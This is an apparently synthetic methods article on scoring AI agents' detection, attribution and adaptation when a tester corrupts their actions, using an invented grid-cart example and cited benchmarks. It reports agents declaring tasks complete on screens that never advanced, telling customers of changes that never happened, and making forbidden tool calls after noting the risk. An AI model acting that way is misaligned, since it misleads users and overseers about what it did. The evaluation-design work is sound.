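# Scoring detection, attribution and adaptation separately when an agent's actions are corrupted

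## What an action-corruption test scores, and why one success rate is not enough

An action-corruption test measures how an agent copes when a tester interferes with its actions on their way to the environment. An agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing one action after another, such as a language model that operates a phone or calls software tools, or a controller that drives a robot. The tester disrupts only the link between the actions the agent chooses and what happens, and does not change the agent's goal or how it observes the world.

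### The loop and the function φ

At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a screenshot or the text a tool returned, and issues an intended action aₜ. An effector, such as a motor, a mouse driver, or the software layer that runs tool calls, carries out the action. The environment then moves from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives the next observation.

On an ordinary benchmark the executed action, the one that takes effect, is identical to the intended one. Corruption puts a function φ between them, so that the environment receives φ(aₜ) in place of aₜ. Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, a test of agents that operate Android phones, write the step in much this form:

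sₜ₊₁ ~ T(sₜ, φ(aₜ))

T gives the probability of each next state. Their full version also lets the tester alter T and the observation, but an action-corruption test leaves both unchanged. Without a fault, φ(a) = a.

The agent never sees φ. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of why small language models repeat calls that have just failed, describes the usual setup, in which the software around the model adds to the transcript after each step both the action exactly as the model wrote it and whatever came back. An agent whose east and west controls are swapped therefore reads "east" in its transcript at a step where it moved west. The agent can read about a fault that produces an error message, but it has to infer a silent one from the mismatch between the action it ordered and what it observed next.

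### Remapping, delay and silent failure

Someone used to an English keyboard presses y on a German one and gets z. This is remapping, with φ(y) = z and φ(z) = y, while most other keys work as expected. A typist who has worked out the swap can cancel it by pressing the other key.

If a robot arm has a delay of two steps, the action executed at step t is aₜ₋₂, so φ needs the history of actions as well as the current one, and φ(aₜ) is a shorthand. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) traces a delay through camera capture, network, computation and command dispatch. While a robot waits for its model to finish computing, it stands idle or replays its last action. An agent can't cancel a delay by choosing different commands, but it can wait for each result or plan further ahead.

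A click that does nothing is a silent failure, and most people respond to it by clicking again. The agent issues the click, φ turns it into no action, and the screen doesn't change.

Real equipment can mix these faults. *Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) notes that in robot control, commands to an actuator can arrive late, go missing or arrive out of order. Some faults also do much more damage than others. In *Was the Model Given the Right Action?*, Apon, Hasan and Rahman (2026) planted 14 errors in the action inputs of a navigation model, a network that predicts what a robot's camera will see next. A reversed sign raised the prediction error by 0.513 on their scale of image difference, while a one-step lag raised it by 0.006. They tested a predictor, not an agent, but the difference matters for agents too, because a fault that barely changes the results gives an agent very little to notice.

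### A cart whose east and west change places

The following example and its numbers are invented. An agent steers a cart on an eight-by-eight grid with the commands north, south, east and west. Position (x, y) is column x from the west and row y from the south. The cart starts at (1, 1) and has to reach (7, 3), which takes eight moves. The agent sees the cart's position after every move. If the cart hits a wall, it stays where it is. A run ends when the cart reaches the goal or after 20 steps.

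From step 4, the tester swaps two of the commands, so that φ(east) = west and φ(west) = east. Step 4 is the onset of the fault. The agent has already gone east three times and now goes north twice, so the swap has no effect until step 6, when the agent orders east from (4, 3) and the cart rolls west to (3, 3). This first use of an affected command is the exposure.

What the agent does next answers three questions.

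- Did it notice? Detection is evidence, in words or behaviour, that the agent treats results as abnormal. An explicit statement that something is wrong is an acknowledgment.
- What did it blame? Attribution is the cause the agent assigns: the effector, the environment, the observation (a wrong position display, say) or its own mistake.
- Did it change in a way that helped? Adaptation is a change of behaviour that suits the fault.

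Words such as "notice" and "blame" refer only to what the agent writes and does, not to any inner experience. Recovery means that performance returns towards its fault-free level. It is distinct from adaptation because an agent can recover without adapting, as one of the following four runs shows.

In one run, the agent writes that the cart has moved the wrong way, names no cause, and keeps ordering it east. The cart reaches the west wall at step 8 and stays there until the steps run out.

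In another run, the agent writes nothing unusual. It orders east again, as its route requires from any column before the seventh. Here the tester had set the exchange to affect only one action, so the second attempt works and the cart reaches the goal at step 10.

A third agent writes that the floor must slope to the west. It moves north to try a different row, orders east, moves west instead, and tries the row above. That would be a sensible response to a sloping floor, but the controls are still exchanged, so the run fails.

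The last agent writes that east and west seem to have changed places. It orders west four times and arrives at step 10.

| What the agent did | How long the fault lasted | Noticed | Blamed | Change that suits the fault | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went on ordering east | To the end | Yes | No cause named | No | Missed |
| Retried | One action | No sign of it | No cause named | No | Step 10 |
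| Changed rows | To the end | Yes | Environment (floor) | No | Missed |
| Ordered west | To the end | Yes | Effector (controls) | Yes | Step 10 |

A pass-or-fail score reduces this to two successes in four. The agent that retried and the agent that worked out the exchange get the same mark, and counting steps does not separate them either. Yet had the exchange lasted, retrying would have driven the cart into the west wall. The two failures look alike as well, although one agent had no explanation and the other had a wrong one. (On the evidence of a single move the floor was a fair guess, and telling such causes apart takes a run designed for the purpose.)

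Published results have the same ambiguity. Liu and colleagues report the drop in success rate from clean to faulty runs and the change in the number of steps. On their tasks with action faults, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of the agent GUI-Owl-1.5 both succeeded 30.4 percent of the time, down from 42.9 and 50.0 percent in clean runs. These figures don't show whether either version noticed that anything was wrong.

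Liu and colleagues examined the runs and found that action faults reduced most agents' performance less than the other kinds of disturbance did. They call this resilience a side effect of the agents' habit of repeating an action when the screen does not change as expected. In other runs, the agent did not notice that its action had had no effect, continued with its plan, and often declared the task complete on a screen that had never advanced.

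### Detection, isolation and accommodation

Control engineers separated these questions long before anyone asked them about language models. Merrill (1984), in *Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines Using Analytical Redundancy*, surveyed a decade of work on the "detection, isolation, and accommodation" of failed engine sensors. Isolation means locating the fault, and accommodation means continuing to operate despite it.

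The earliest test in the survey, which Wallhagen and Arpasi reported in April 1974, used a turbojet with two sensors. Their program compared the rate of change of each reading with fixed limits and declared a failure after four violations in a row. Each sensor had its own check, so detecting a fault also located it. The program then replaced the lost reading with an estimate looked up from the remaining engine variables. This accommodation was partial. The engine still reached 92 percent of its maximum thrust with one sensor lost and 87 percent with both lost, but the time allowed for acceleration had to rise from 3 to 30 seconds.

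Isolation becomes a separate problem when a fault is small or slow. *Advanced Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation of Sensor Failures* (Merrill, DeLaat and Bruton, 1987) describes a program that runs six estimators side by side for an F100 turbofan with five engine sensors. One estimator uses every sensor, and each of the other five leaves out a different one, so each estimator is in effect a hypothesis about which sensor, if any, is faulty. When the fan-speed sensor drifts, its bad readings affect every estimator except the one that omits it. The program measures how much better each of the five fits the data than the estimator that uses every sensor. If the largest improvement passes a threshold, the program declares the omitted sensor faulty and drops its readings.

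The standard vocabulary follows the same order. In *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, Isermann and Ballé (1997) define fault detection as determining which faults are present and when. Fault isolation follows detection and determines the faults' kind and location. Their list has no entry for accommodation, and the nearest term is supervision, which means monitoring a system and taking suitable action to keep it running when faults occur. Detection and isolation also need different methods. The classical detection technique is to check whether a measured output has crossed a limit, but such checks usually do not allow a diagnosis, according to Isermann's *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*.

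In an action-corruption test, detection keeps its name, isolation corresponds to attribution, and accommodation corresponds to adaptation. The parallel is inexact because most of the jet-engine work concerned sensors, whereas a corrupted action is an effector fault. Merrill's survey describes a detection filter by Meserole that monitored 15 components, including sensors, actuators and turbines. This is closer to the problem of an agent that must decide whether a fault lies in its observations, its effectors or the environment.

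### What an agent's own words add

The engine program attributed a fault to one of five sensors that its designers had listed in advance. A language model writes its explanation in free text and can attribute a problem to anything, including the controls, the floor, the position display or its own arithmetic. Fault-injection tests of conventional software had no such explanations to score, so they measured recovery. Kraishan (2026) points out in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that "conventional software has no awareness to measure", while an agent's output at least includes an interpretation of the situation.

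The tester thus has two records, the agent's statements and its actions, and they can disagree. The cart agent reported a wrong move but kept ordering east. An agent may also change course without explaining why. Kraishan coded detection from text alone and acknowledges that his data count an agent that noticed but said nothing as not having noticed. Real agents do notice problems and fail to fix them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a flagged deviation in 31 percent of 95 failed runs, with no response that removed the faulty state.

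### Three failures, three repairs

An agent that never saw the problem and one that saw it but could not get round it "call for different fixes", in Kraishan's words. The obvious fix for the first is to check after every action whether the result matched the order. Asking for this in the prompt may not be enough. When Kraishan added a line telling two related models to check each tool result, detection hardly changed. Liu and colleagues instead built the check into the agent's loop. Before each action, the same model is queried separately about, among other things, whether the last action had its intended effect, and a detected problem triggers a short recovery routine. Failed tasks fell from 60 to 50 with faults present, but they also fell from 44 to 35 without faults, so the gain may owe little to better detection of corrupted actions. A separate detection score could settle this in a way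 that a count of failed tasks cannot.

The agent that blamed the floor was already checking its results, but it also needed a way to test its explanation, for instance by ordering west once and watching where the cart went. Acting on an incomplete diagnosis can be worse than doing nothing. Apon and colleagues found three discrepancies between how their navigation model had received actions in training and how its evaluation code prepared them. Correcting all three cut the prediction error by 42 percent, but correcting only one, a constant missing from most of the inputs, raised the error above its uncorrected level. For this reason, their diagnostic tool has separate scores for detection, explanation and repair. On a final test with 91 mismatched pairs of training and evaluation code, it detected all 91 mismatches, explained 73 exactly, and repaired the 38 that could be fixed by converting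 the existing inputs.

An agent may also notice the fault, explain it correctly and still have no useful response. More checking will not help it, but it may need practice at planning with altered controls, a second route to the goal, or permission to stop and ask for help. Some faults are impossible to compensate for within the run. If the tester had silently and permanently dropped both east and west moves, the cart could never have left its column, even if the agent understood why.

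## Designing runs in which the cause can be identified

One of the four cart agents blamed a sloping floor when the tester had swapped its controls. A scorer can fairly mark that answer wrong only if the agent had some way to identify the real cause. An agent with one cart and no other evidence can rule out some kinds of floor but never all of them.

### One cart cannot separate its controls from the floor

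When the controls are faulty and the floor is normal, the next state follows T(s′ | s, φ(a)). Now suppose that the controls work and the floor has changed, so that the next state follows a different function T′:

T′(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, φ(a))

Such a T′ exists for every φ, because the right-hand side is already a complete rule for how the cart moves. The probability of a whole run is the product of one such term per step and the probabilities of the agent's choices. The terms are equal by definition, and the choices are equally probable because they depend only on what the agent has ordered and seen so far. Any run is therefore exactly as likely under faulty controls as under the matching change in the floor.

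Robot engineers make use of this. Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020), in *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch*, work on training robots in simulators whose physics differ from reality. The method they start from leaves the simulator alone and alters the agent's actions on the way in, so that the simulated robot moves more like the real one. For the agent, they note, this amounts to a new transition function:

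P_g(s′ | s, a) = Σ_ã P_s(s′ | s, ã) π_g(ã | s, a)

Here P_s is the simulator's own transition function, and π_g(ã | s, a) is the probability that the alteration replaces action a with ã in state s. The cart's swapped controls are the special case in which each command always has the same replacement.

*Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (2022) proves a related worst-case result. An agent that loses control of its actions to an opponent for a fixed share of the time can guarantee itself the same outcome as an agent that keeps control but faces the worst of a certain set of changed dynamics. The proof requires a reward that depends only on states. The cart argument similarly requires that the agent get information about the executed command only through its effect on the state. If going west burned more fuel than going east and the agent could read the fuel gauge,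 it could tell which command the motor had received. If commands are delayed, the state must also include those still in the queue.

Every action fault has a matching change in the dynamics, but many changes in the dynamics, such as a slope, match no action fault. On a floor that slopes west, an order to go west still moves the cart west, whereas swapped east and west controls would send it east, so the agent can tell the two apart by giving that order once. But it can't rule out a floor that reverses every east-west movement, such as a bed of geared rollers.

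Suppose that the agent has ruled out the slope and gives a probability of 0.5 to the controls and 0.5 to a reversing floor. (These probabilities, like the rest of the cart example, are invented.) It orders east once more and the cart moves west. Both explanations predict this with certainty, so by Bayes' rule:

P(controls | cart moves west) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The agent can repeat the test until its steps run out and the answer will still be 0.5.

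This ambiguity invalidates only the attribution score. Desai and colleagues prove that when two transition functions are equal, the best policy under one is also the best under the other. The agent should order west to go east whichever explanation is true, so a tester can still score detection and recovery in a run with one cart. The cause matters when the agent has to do something else, such as take another cart or tell a mechanic what to repair.

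### Evidence that separates the explanations

Put a second cart on the same floor, with its own controls, and let the agent order it east. If the first cart's controls are at fault, the second cart moves normally with probability 0.95. If the floor is at fault, it moves normally with probability 0.05. One normal move gives:

P(controls | second cart moves normally) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

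A reversed move would have lowered the probability assigned to the controls to 0.05. Some doubt remains because, for example, both carts might share software, or the floor might reverse movement only in places. Repeating the test doesn't remove this doubt. If the second cart is on a normal patch, it will move normally every time, so a second test on the same square adds much less information than the first.

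People face the same problem with their own bodies. *Motor Control* gives the example of someone who swings at a ball with both arms and misses, which could be due to either arm or a gust of wind. Researchers test how people assign such errors by having them switch limbs. *Enhanced crosslimb transfer of force-field learning* explains that an error someone attributes to one limb should change only how that limb moves, while an error attributed to the world should also affect the other limb.

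Kong, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Credit assignment between body and object probed by an object transportation task*, changed the limb and the object separately. Volunteers carried a water-filled cup with the right hand until they had learned its weight. They then switched to the left hand, to an identical second cup, or to both, and the experimenters emptied the cup before the test. People who expect a full cup lift an empty one too high, so the height of the movement measured how much of the learning had carried over. Compared with changing both, keeping the same hand preserved a further 58 percent of the learning, and keeping the same cup a further 25 percent. Most of the learning therefore stayed with the hand, even though the volunteers had learned the weight of a cup.

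A second cart can serve the same purpose. It gives the agent evidence and shows the tester which explanation the agent is acting on. An agent that blames the first cart's controls should steer the second one normally, while one that blames the floor should reverse its orders from the start.

Some evidence doesn't require a second effector. If a ball that nobody is steering rolls across the grid from west to east and keeps going, the floor is probably normal. A log of executed commands shows whether the motor received "east" or "west", provided that it records commands after the point where the fault could change them. The agent's own transcript records them before that point. A second sensor, such as an overhead camera, shows whether the position display is accurate.

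Comparing a faulty run with a fault-free one helps diagnose some faults but not others. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of runtime fault in five multi-agent applications and asked language models to diagnose them from the recorded traces. When they added a trace of the same task without the fault, a 14-billion-parameter model listed oversized responses among its top three diagnoses 55 percentage points more often. The added trace did not help diagnose forged verdicts from a guardrail, a check meant to block forbidden requests, because a forged "pass" looks the same as a genuine one.

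### Four causes with the same first symptom

To score attribution, a tester needs runs that start with the same symptoms but have different causes. If a controls fault always appeared as a reversed move and a display fault always appeared as a frozen number, an agent could learn to name the cause from the symptom without investigating.

In each of four conditions, the agent plans to go east from (4, 3) at step 6, and the display then shows (3, 3). In the first condition the tester has swapped the controls, in the second the floor reverses east-west movement, and in the third the display mirrors positions about column 4. All three faults start at step 4 and have no effect until step 6. In the fourth condition there is no fault, and the agent orders west by mistake.

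| Cause | Ordered / executed at step 6 | Cart's position on camera | Second cart, ordered east, on the display | Order that now helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effector (controls) | East / west | (3, 3) | Moves east | West |
| Environment (floor) | East / east | (3, 3) | Moves west | West |
| Observation (display) | East / east | (5, 3) | Moves west | East |
| Agent's own mistake | West / west | (3, 3) | Moves east | East |

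The agent can use the second cart to tell a problem with the controls from a problem with the floor. It needs the camera to tell a problem with the floor from a problem with the display, because it watches both carts on the same display. Comparing the command log and the camera footage with the agent's own transcript distinguishes all four causes. Every run should offer the same instruments, since a camera available only in display-fault runs would reveal the cause.

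The display condition also penalises an agent that adapts before investigating. The cart is already on course, so an agent that ignores the display and keeps ordering east arrives at step 8, as it would without a fault. An agent that assumes the controls have been exchanged and orders west drives away from the goal.

### Mistakes that a tester cannot plant

A tester can swap controls or mirror a display, but can't make the agent err. If the tester changes "east" to "west" after the agent has written it, the tester has corrupted the action, and changing the transcript to match only hides the corruption. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction in their benchmark, which covers faults in the execution environment but not the model's reasoning errors.

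The most faithful substitute is a mistake that occurred naturally. The tester runs the task many times without introducing a fault, picks out runs in which the agent went wrong by itself, and checks that the suspected step was responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a check, in which the action at that step is corrected and the rest of the run unfolds again. If the failure disappears, the step was decisive, though a failed run may contain several such steps. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes a similar tool, DoVer, which alters an intermediate state and checks whether the failure goes away. A single replay proves little when the model's output varies. In Zhang and colleagues' study, repeating one model's diagnoses at temperature 0, the setting meant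 to minimise randomness, changed 48 percent of its first choices.

Asking a language model to find the mistakes would be quicker, but results so far are poor. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that look for failures in agents' records, tested eleven models on 126 failed runs in which people had marked the decisive step. The best model, GPT-5.5, named the right step in 45 percent of them. In a separate comparison, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45 and 50 percent.

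Natural mistakes rarely happen at the step a tester wants. To control the timing, the tester can start the agent partway through a prepared transcript in which the order at step 6 is mistakenly "west". This tests whether the agent notices the wrong order in the record when the result looks odd. But the agent may treat a mistake it was given differently from one it made, so these runs need their own label in the results.

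### Evidence that the agent never collects

Supplying a second cart doesn't ensure that the agent will use it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents obtain evidence that is available to them. It planted four kinds of fault in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service environment with retail and airline tasks, and collected 1,191 runs from five models. One fault is a silently dropped action. The agent asks the booking system to change a reservation, the fault injector blocks the change, and the tool still reports success. If the agent reads the reservation again, it finds the old flight.

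He and colleagues define what counts as valid counterevidence to the false report. It must come from a source at least as authoritative as the report, concern the same reservation and the same request, and be unaltered by the fault. It must also be enough to contradict the report given what the agent, not the tester, already knows. To meet this last condition in the cart case, the instructions have to state that the second cart has its own controls. Otherwise the agent can infer very little from the second cart's normal move.

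In the paper's main analysis of 141 runs with the dropped update, the agent relied on the false report in 101, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. The counterevidence appeared before the agent first used the supposed change in 17 of those 101 runs, appeared afterwards in 27, and never appeared in 57. The paper's figures for each model also show that the counterevidence arrived in time in 57 of the 141 runs, and that the agent avoided the error in 40 of these. The agent made the error in all of the other 84 runs.

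Whether the evidence arrived in time depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna had it in time in all 29 runs, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro never obtained it in 30. It also depended on the interface. After He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which the agent relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. They call the comparison between early, late and absent evidence descriptive, because arrival and error are both outcomes of the same runs. Even so, the comparison is a strong reason not to use an overall error rate to measure how agents treat contrary evidence, since most of the agents that erred hadn't seen any.

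Agents can also overlook visible evidence. Another fault moved the return date of a round trip earlier, so that it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same record. The agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

An attribution test should therefore record, for each run, whether the agent obtained evidence that could distinguish between the possible causes before it named one. An agent that never moves the second cart has failed to investigate. If it moves the cart, sees a normal move and still blames the floor, it has failed to draw the conclusion. Neither criticism is fair in a run with only one cart, because the agent has no second cart to test. The tester should take the timing of the evidence from the logs and check by hand any events that need interpretation. The best automated method that He and colleagues tried identified, in only 45 of 88 runs, the exact step at which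 the agent first relied on the false fact.

### Checks to make before scoring

Every condition also needs control runs with no fault. The tester assigns each control run an onset step in the same way as for the faulty runs and scores it the same way, but nothing changes at that step. If agents often write that the cart is misbehaving soon after step 6 of a control run, similar remarks in the faulty runs are weak evidence of detection. False alarms can be very common. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a 1.7-billion-parameter model recognised only one of 25 fault-free traces as fault-free, while a 14-billion-parameter model recognised 24.

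Controls also prevent an agent from learning to treat a particular event as a sign of a fault. In Kong and colleagues' main test, the water always disappeared when the volunteers changed hands or cups, so they could have learned to expect a light cup whenever they made a change. The experimenters therefore mixed in blocks in which the volunteers made the same change and the cup stayed full. A cart test likewise needs runs in which the second cart is present and there is no fault.

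Testing an agent with a fault shows how it copes only if it can do the task without one. He and colleagues therefore ran a faulted case only on models that had first solved the fault-free version. For one of their faults, this left each model with between 18 and 22 of the 30 cases, and not always the same ones, so they repeated the analysis on the cases that every model had solved.

The tester should then prove that recovery is possible by recording a run that recovers with the fault switched on. A fault-free run can't show this. He et al. require a similar proof for evidence. Each of their cases comes with a recorded continuation, called a witness, in which the counterevidence appears before first use through ordinary tools and permissions. The witness need not finish the task, so an action-corruption test must also show recovery. In the cart example, one run can show both the counterevidence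 and the recovery. The agent orders the second cart east at step 7, sees it move normally, then orders the first cart west four times and arrives at step 11, within the limit of 20. If the tester finds no such run, the case remains unproven, since an untried path may exist.

A fault may never take effect, even after the tester switches it on. He et al. logged each intervention and found that it had triggered in 1,189 of their 1,191 runs. Even a fault that triggers can leave no visible mark. For example, dropping an order to go east changes nothing if the cart is already against the east wall. Zhang et al. therefore compared every faulty trace with its fault-free partner to look for the expected signal. When they delayed a tool by 15 seconds, the median difference was exactly 15 seconds. When they applied the same delay to messages between agents, the difference ranged from minus 3 to plus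 26 seconds because the receiving agent's working time varied so much. They repaired faults that left no signal instead of dropping those cases, which would have made the collection easier.

The injector's log must stay out of the agent's sight, and so must any other sign of the injector. Zhao and colleagues propose five checks for planted faults:

1. The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
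2. A simple method that knows only how the tester built the data can't find the fault.
3. Runs with and without the fault look alike overall.
4. The correct answer comes from the point of injection, independently of any detector.
5. People who read a sample agree that the fault is real, and the underlying data don't rest on guesswork.

The faults that Zhao and colleagues planted did not pass the checks. In one set, they edited records of software agents' work. In the original records, each step that touched a file linked back to the most recent earlier step on that file, and each edit redirected or deleted one of these links. Unedited records never broke this pattern, so a method that looked only for breaks in it could, without determining what had gone wrong, find all 188 planted faults and raise no false alarms on the 188 clean records. Zhao and colleagues built a second set to remove this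 giveaway, but the first three checks remained undecided, and people had not validated either set. They therefore do not treat the results on either set as evidence.

They edited finished records, whereas an action-corruption test interferes with a live run, which makes some of the checks easier to pass. The simulator automatically computes the consequences of a swapped command, and the tester knows the cause from φ. The second check can still fail. Swapped commands might take a few milliseconds longer, the fault might always start at step 4, or an error text might contain the word "remap". To look for such leaks, the tester can train a simple classifier on timings, step numbers and message lengths, leaving out the cart's movements, and see whether it predicts the condition better than chance.

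A classifier that finds no leak is reassuring only if it would have detected one. Zhao and colleagues tested this by planting known giveaways and found that only three of the six controls on their second set could detect one. A cart tester can do the same by adding 40 milliseconds to every exchanged command and checking that the classifier detects the change.

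## Deciding what counts as noticing: statements and behaviour

After a run, a coder (a person or another language model) decides from the transcript and command log whether the agent noticed the fault. The coder needs to record what the agent wrote and what it did in separate columns, because signs of noticing often appear in one without the other.

### Signs in words and signs in behaviour

A statement is a sign of noticing if the agent writes, after seeing a result, that the result is unexpected or wrong. The statement can be in a message to the user or in the visible reasoning that many models write before they act. The coder should record where it appears, since the user may never read the reasoning. A model that shows no reasoning has fewer places to express doubt, so it is fairer to compare it with other models on messages alone. "Let me check the position" doesn't count as noticing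 because it only announces an action, and neither does "if a move fails I will try again" at the start of a run, because it is only a plan.

The behavioural signs of noticing are checks, tests and pauses. An agent checks a result when it consults an instrument it had been ignoring, such as the overhead camera. It tests an action when it gives a command to find out how the controls respond, rather than to get closer to the goal. It pauses when it waits or stops to ask, even though its plan has a next step.

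A cautious agent may do any of these without a fault, so the coder needs to know how often they happen in control runs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents move the second cart soon after step 6 in 20 of 50 faulty runs and 1 of 50 control runs. The move is 20 times as common when there is a fault, which makes it good evidence of noticing.

A bare retry, in which the agent repeats its order without comment, is much weaker evidence of noticing. In the cart runs, a second order to go east is also the next move on the route, and agents give it in nearly every control run. Control runs are less help with a dropped click, because a click that works usually leaves nothing to click again. The coder can instead ask what an agent would do if it saw only the current screen and had forgotten its last action. It would click the button, because the button is still there, so a second click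 doesn't show that the agent compared the result with its order.

Published retry rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Kraishan's experiments, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after a fault in 12.5 to 22.2 percent of trials, depending on the fault. They did so with identical arguments in under 2 percent of trials. An agent that changed the arguments might have been looking for a way round the problem, or might just have had several files to read. Kraishan gives no matching rate for fault-free trials, so we can't tell how often agents would make repeated calls anyway. Some retries come from the software around the agent. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, a workbench for testing how agents handle tool faults, describe a software wrapper that repeats a timed-out call without adding a step to the agent's run.

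### Coding one run step by step

The sheet below covers part of a run in which the tester swapped east and west at step 4. Each row shows the position the agent sees before it acts, what it writes, and what it does. Reading the camera or moving the second cart uses one step.

The statement column has three codes: none, doubt, and problem stated. The behaviour column has six: as planned, repeat, pause, check, test, and change. "Change" means an order that departs from the original plan so as to reach the goal.

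| Step | Position shown | Agent writes | Agent does | Statement | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | (4, 3) | "Three squares east to go." | Orders east | None | As planned |
| 7 | (3, 3) | "Continuing east." | Orders east | None | Repeat |
| 8 | (2, 3) | "Let me look at the camera." | Reads the camera | None | Check |
| 9 | (2, 3) | "I expected column 6. I may have miscounted." | Orders the second cart east | Doubt | Test |
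| 10 | (2, 3) | "East and west are reversed on my cart." | Orders west | Problem stated | Change |
| 11 | (3, 3) | "Continuing." | Orders west | None | Change |

The agent orders west three more times and arrives at step 14.

At step 7 the cart has gone the wrong way, but the agent's words and order would suit a cart that had just arrived at (3, 3), so the coder records a repeat and no statement. At step 8 the agent's behaviour changes before its words do. At step 9 the agent remarks on the mismatch but explains it as its own mistake. The coder still records a doubt, and enters the suspected mistake on the separate attribution sheet, along with the claim about the controls at step 10.

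The first behavioural sign comes at step 8, the first doubt at step 9 and the first acknowledgment at step 10. A coder who read only the agent's response to the first wrong move would have recorded that the agent noticed nothing. The coder should also code the steps in order, with the later rows covered, because anyone who has read step 10 will be tempted to find suspicion in step 7.

The order at step 10 counts as both a sign of noticing and an adaptation. If it were the only sign of noticing in the run, the detection and adaptation scores would rest on the same evidence. The coder should mark such runs.

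### Two published schemes

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent's words and behaviour on one scale. It tests for hallucinated actions, defined as actions that contradict the agent's instructions, its history or what it can currently see. One of its six settings resembles action corruption. An agent in a simulated company has to send new passwords to two colleagues, Mike and Mark. Its click to move from Mike's chat to Mark's fails, and it sends Mark's password to Mike although the page still shows Mike's name. In this setting, the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, hallucinated in 21 to 56 percent of cases.

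A judge model reads the agent's reasoning and its next action and gives a score of 2, 1 or 0. The wording of the rubric varies with the setting. When a colleague asks the agent something it can't know, the agent scores 2 if it recognises that it can't know the answer and asks for clarification. It scores 1 if it acknowledges the question but responds without clearly recognising its own limits. It scores 0 if it ignores the question, makes up an answer or ends the task too early.

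Applied to the cart, a scale of this kind would work as follows.

| | Suitable change of behaviour | No suitable change |
|---|---|---|
| Says that something is wrong | 2 | No clear score |
| Says nothing | 1 | 0 |

The empty cell is for the agent that wrote that the cart had moved the wrong way but kept ordering it east. That agent deserves more than 0 for detection, but a 1 would give it the same score as an agent that silently steered to the goal. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of unsafe tool calls, uses a separate label for similar runs, in which a model mentions a risk in its reasoning but makes the forbidden call anyway.

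A score of 0 also merges two failures that Zhang et al. distinguish in their analysis, inventing an answer and not registering the colleague's reply at all. Averaging loses more information, because an agent that always scores 1 has the same mean as one that alternates between 2 and 0. The benchmark partly makes up for this by also reporting the share of zeros.

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the information given to agents (the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, or the descriptions of tools). They examined 30 runs in which the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task that it had solved with the original information. They gave each run two labels, one for the highest grade of awareness that the agent put into words and one for its behaviour at the first observable error.

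| Highest awareness in words | Runs |
|---|---|
| No sign that a value or conclusion might be wrong | 27 |
| A tentative or passing doubt | 2 |
| A sustained statement of a specific problem | 1 |
| Suspicion of the instruction, context or tool itself | 0 |

In 13 of the 30 runs, the agent's first error was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward. Only one agent clearly stated that there was a problem. It concluded that it couldn't finish the task and stopped without asking the user or rechecking the source. That run can be classified with two labels but doesn't fit anywhere on the three-point scale.

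A cart tester could borrow the two labels, for awareness and behaviour, but would need to change both. The top awareness grade measures attribution, because it requires the agent to name the source of the problem. An agent that was certain its result was wrong but blamed itself could not receive that grade. The behaviour labels cover six kinds of error, such as inventing content or leaving out a requirement, but include none for running a check or a test.

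The counts also don't predict how often agents overlook corrupted actions, because an altered document may contain nothing that conflicts with what the agent already knows, while a reversed move conflicts with the order the agent has just given. Xu and colleagues observe that stated doubt did not coincide with successful recovery in these runs, but it couldn't have, because their sample included only failures. A tester has to code the successful runs too to find out whether noticing helps.

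### People correct errors that they do not report

People can correct an error and still report that they made none. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, analysed 14,841 typing errors. Volunteers heard a word, had 1.8 seconds to type it, and then said whether they had made an error. The instructions stressed that a corrected error still counted. In the first experiment, volunteers used the backspace key in 900 mistyped words and reported no error in 173 of them (19 percent). In the second, they had to type out "yes" or "no", which ruled out a slip on a single answer key. They still reported no error in 394 of the 3,817 mistyped words in which they used backspace (10 percent).

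Forgetting doesn't seem to explain why some corrections went unreported. People best remember the beginning and end of a sequence, so forgotten corrections should cluster in the middle of words, and the unreported ones did not. In unreported corrections, the new letter followed the backspace after 164 milliseconds on average, compared with 182 in reported ones. Volunteers also failed to report 23 percent of the corrections that produced the right word but only 11 percent of those that didn't. If agents behaved similarly, a score based on statements alone would miss some successful corrections. Pinet and Nozari set out to show that unreported corrections occur, not that they are typical, and most people reported most of theirs.

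In Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, thirteen people drew straight lines on a tablet with the drawing hand hidden. They saw the line in a mirror, and on some trials a computer tilted it by 2 to 10 degrees. They steered the other way to make the line look straight, but when asked which way the hand had gone, they grossly underestimated how far it had strayed. In Mackrous and Proteau (2016), *Visual Online Control of Goal-Directed Aiming Movements in Children*, even the youngest children, aged five, corrected for sudden jumps of a cursor, and participants made these corrections even when they did not consciously detect the jump.

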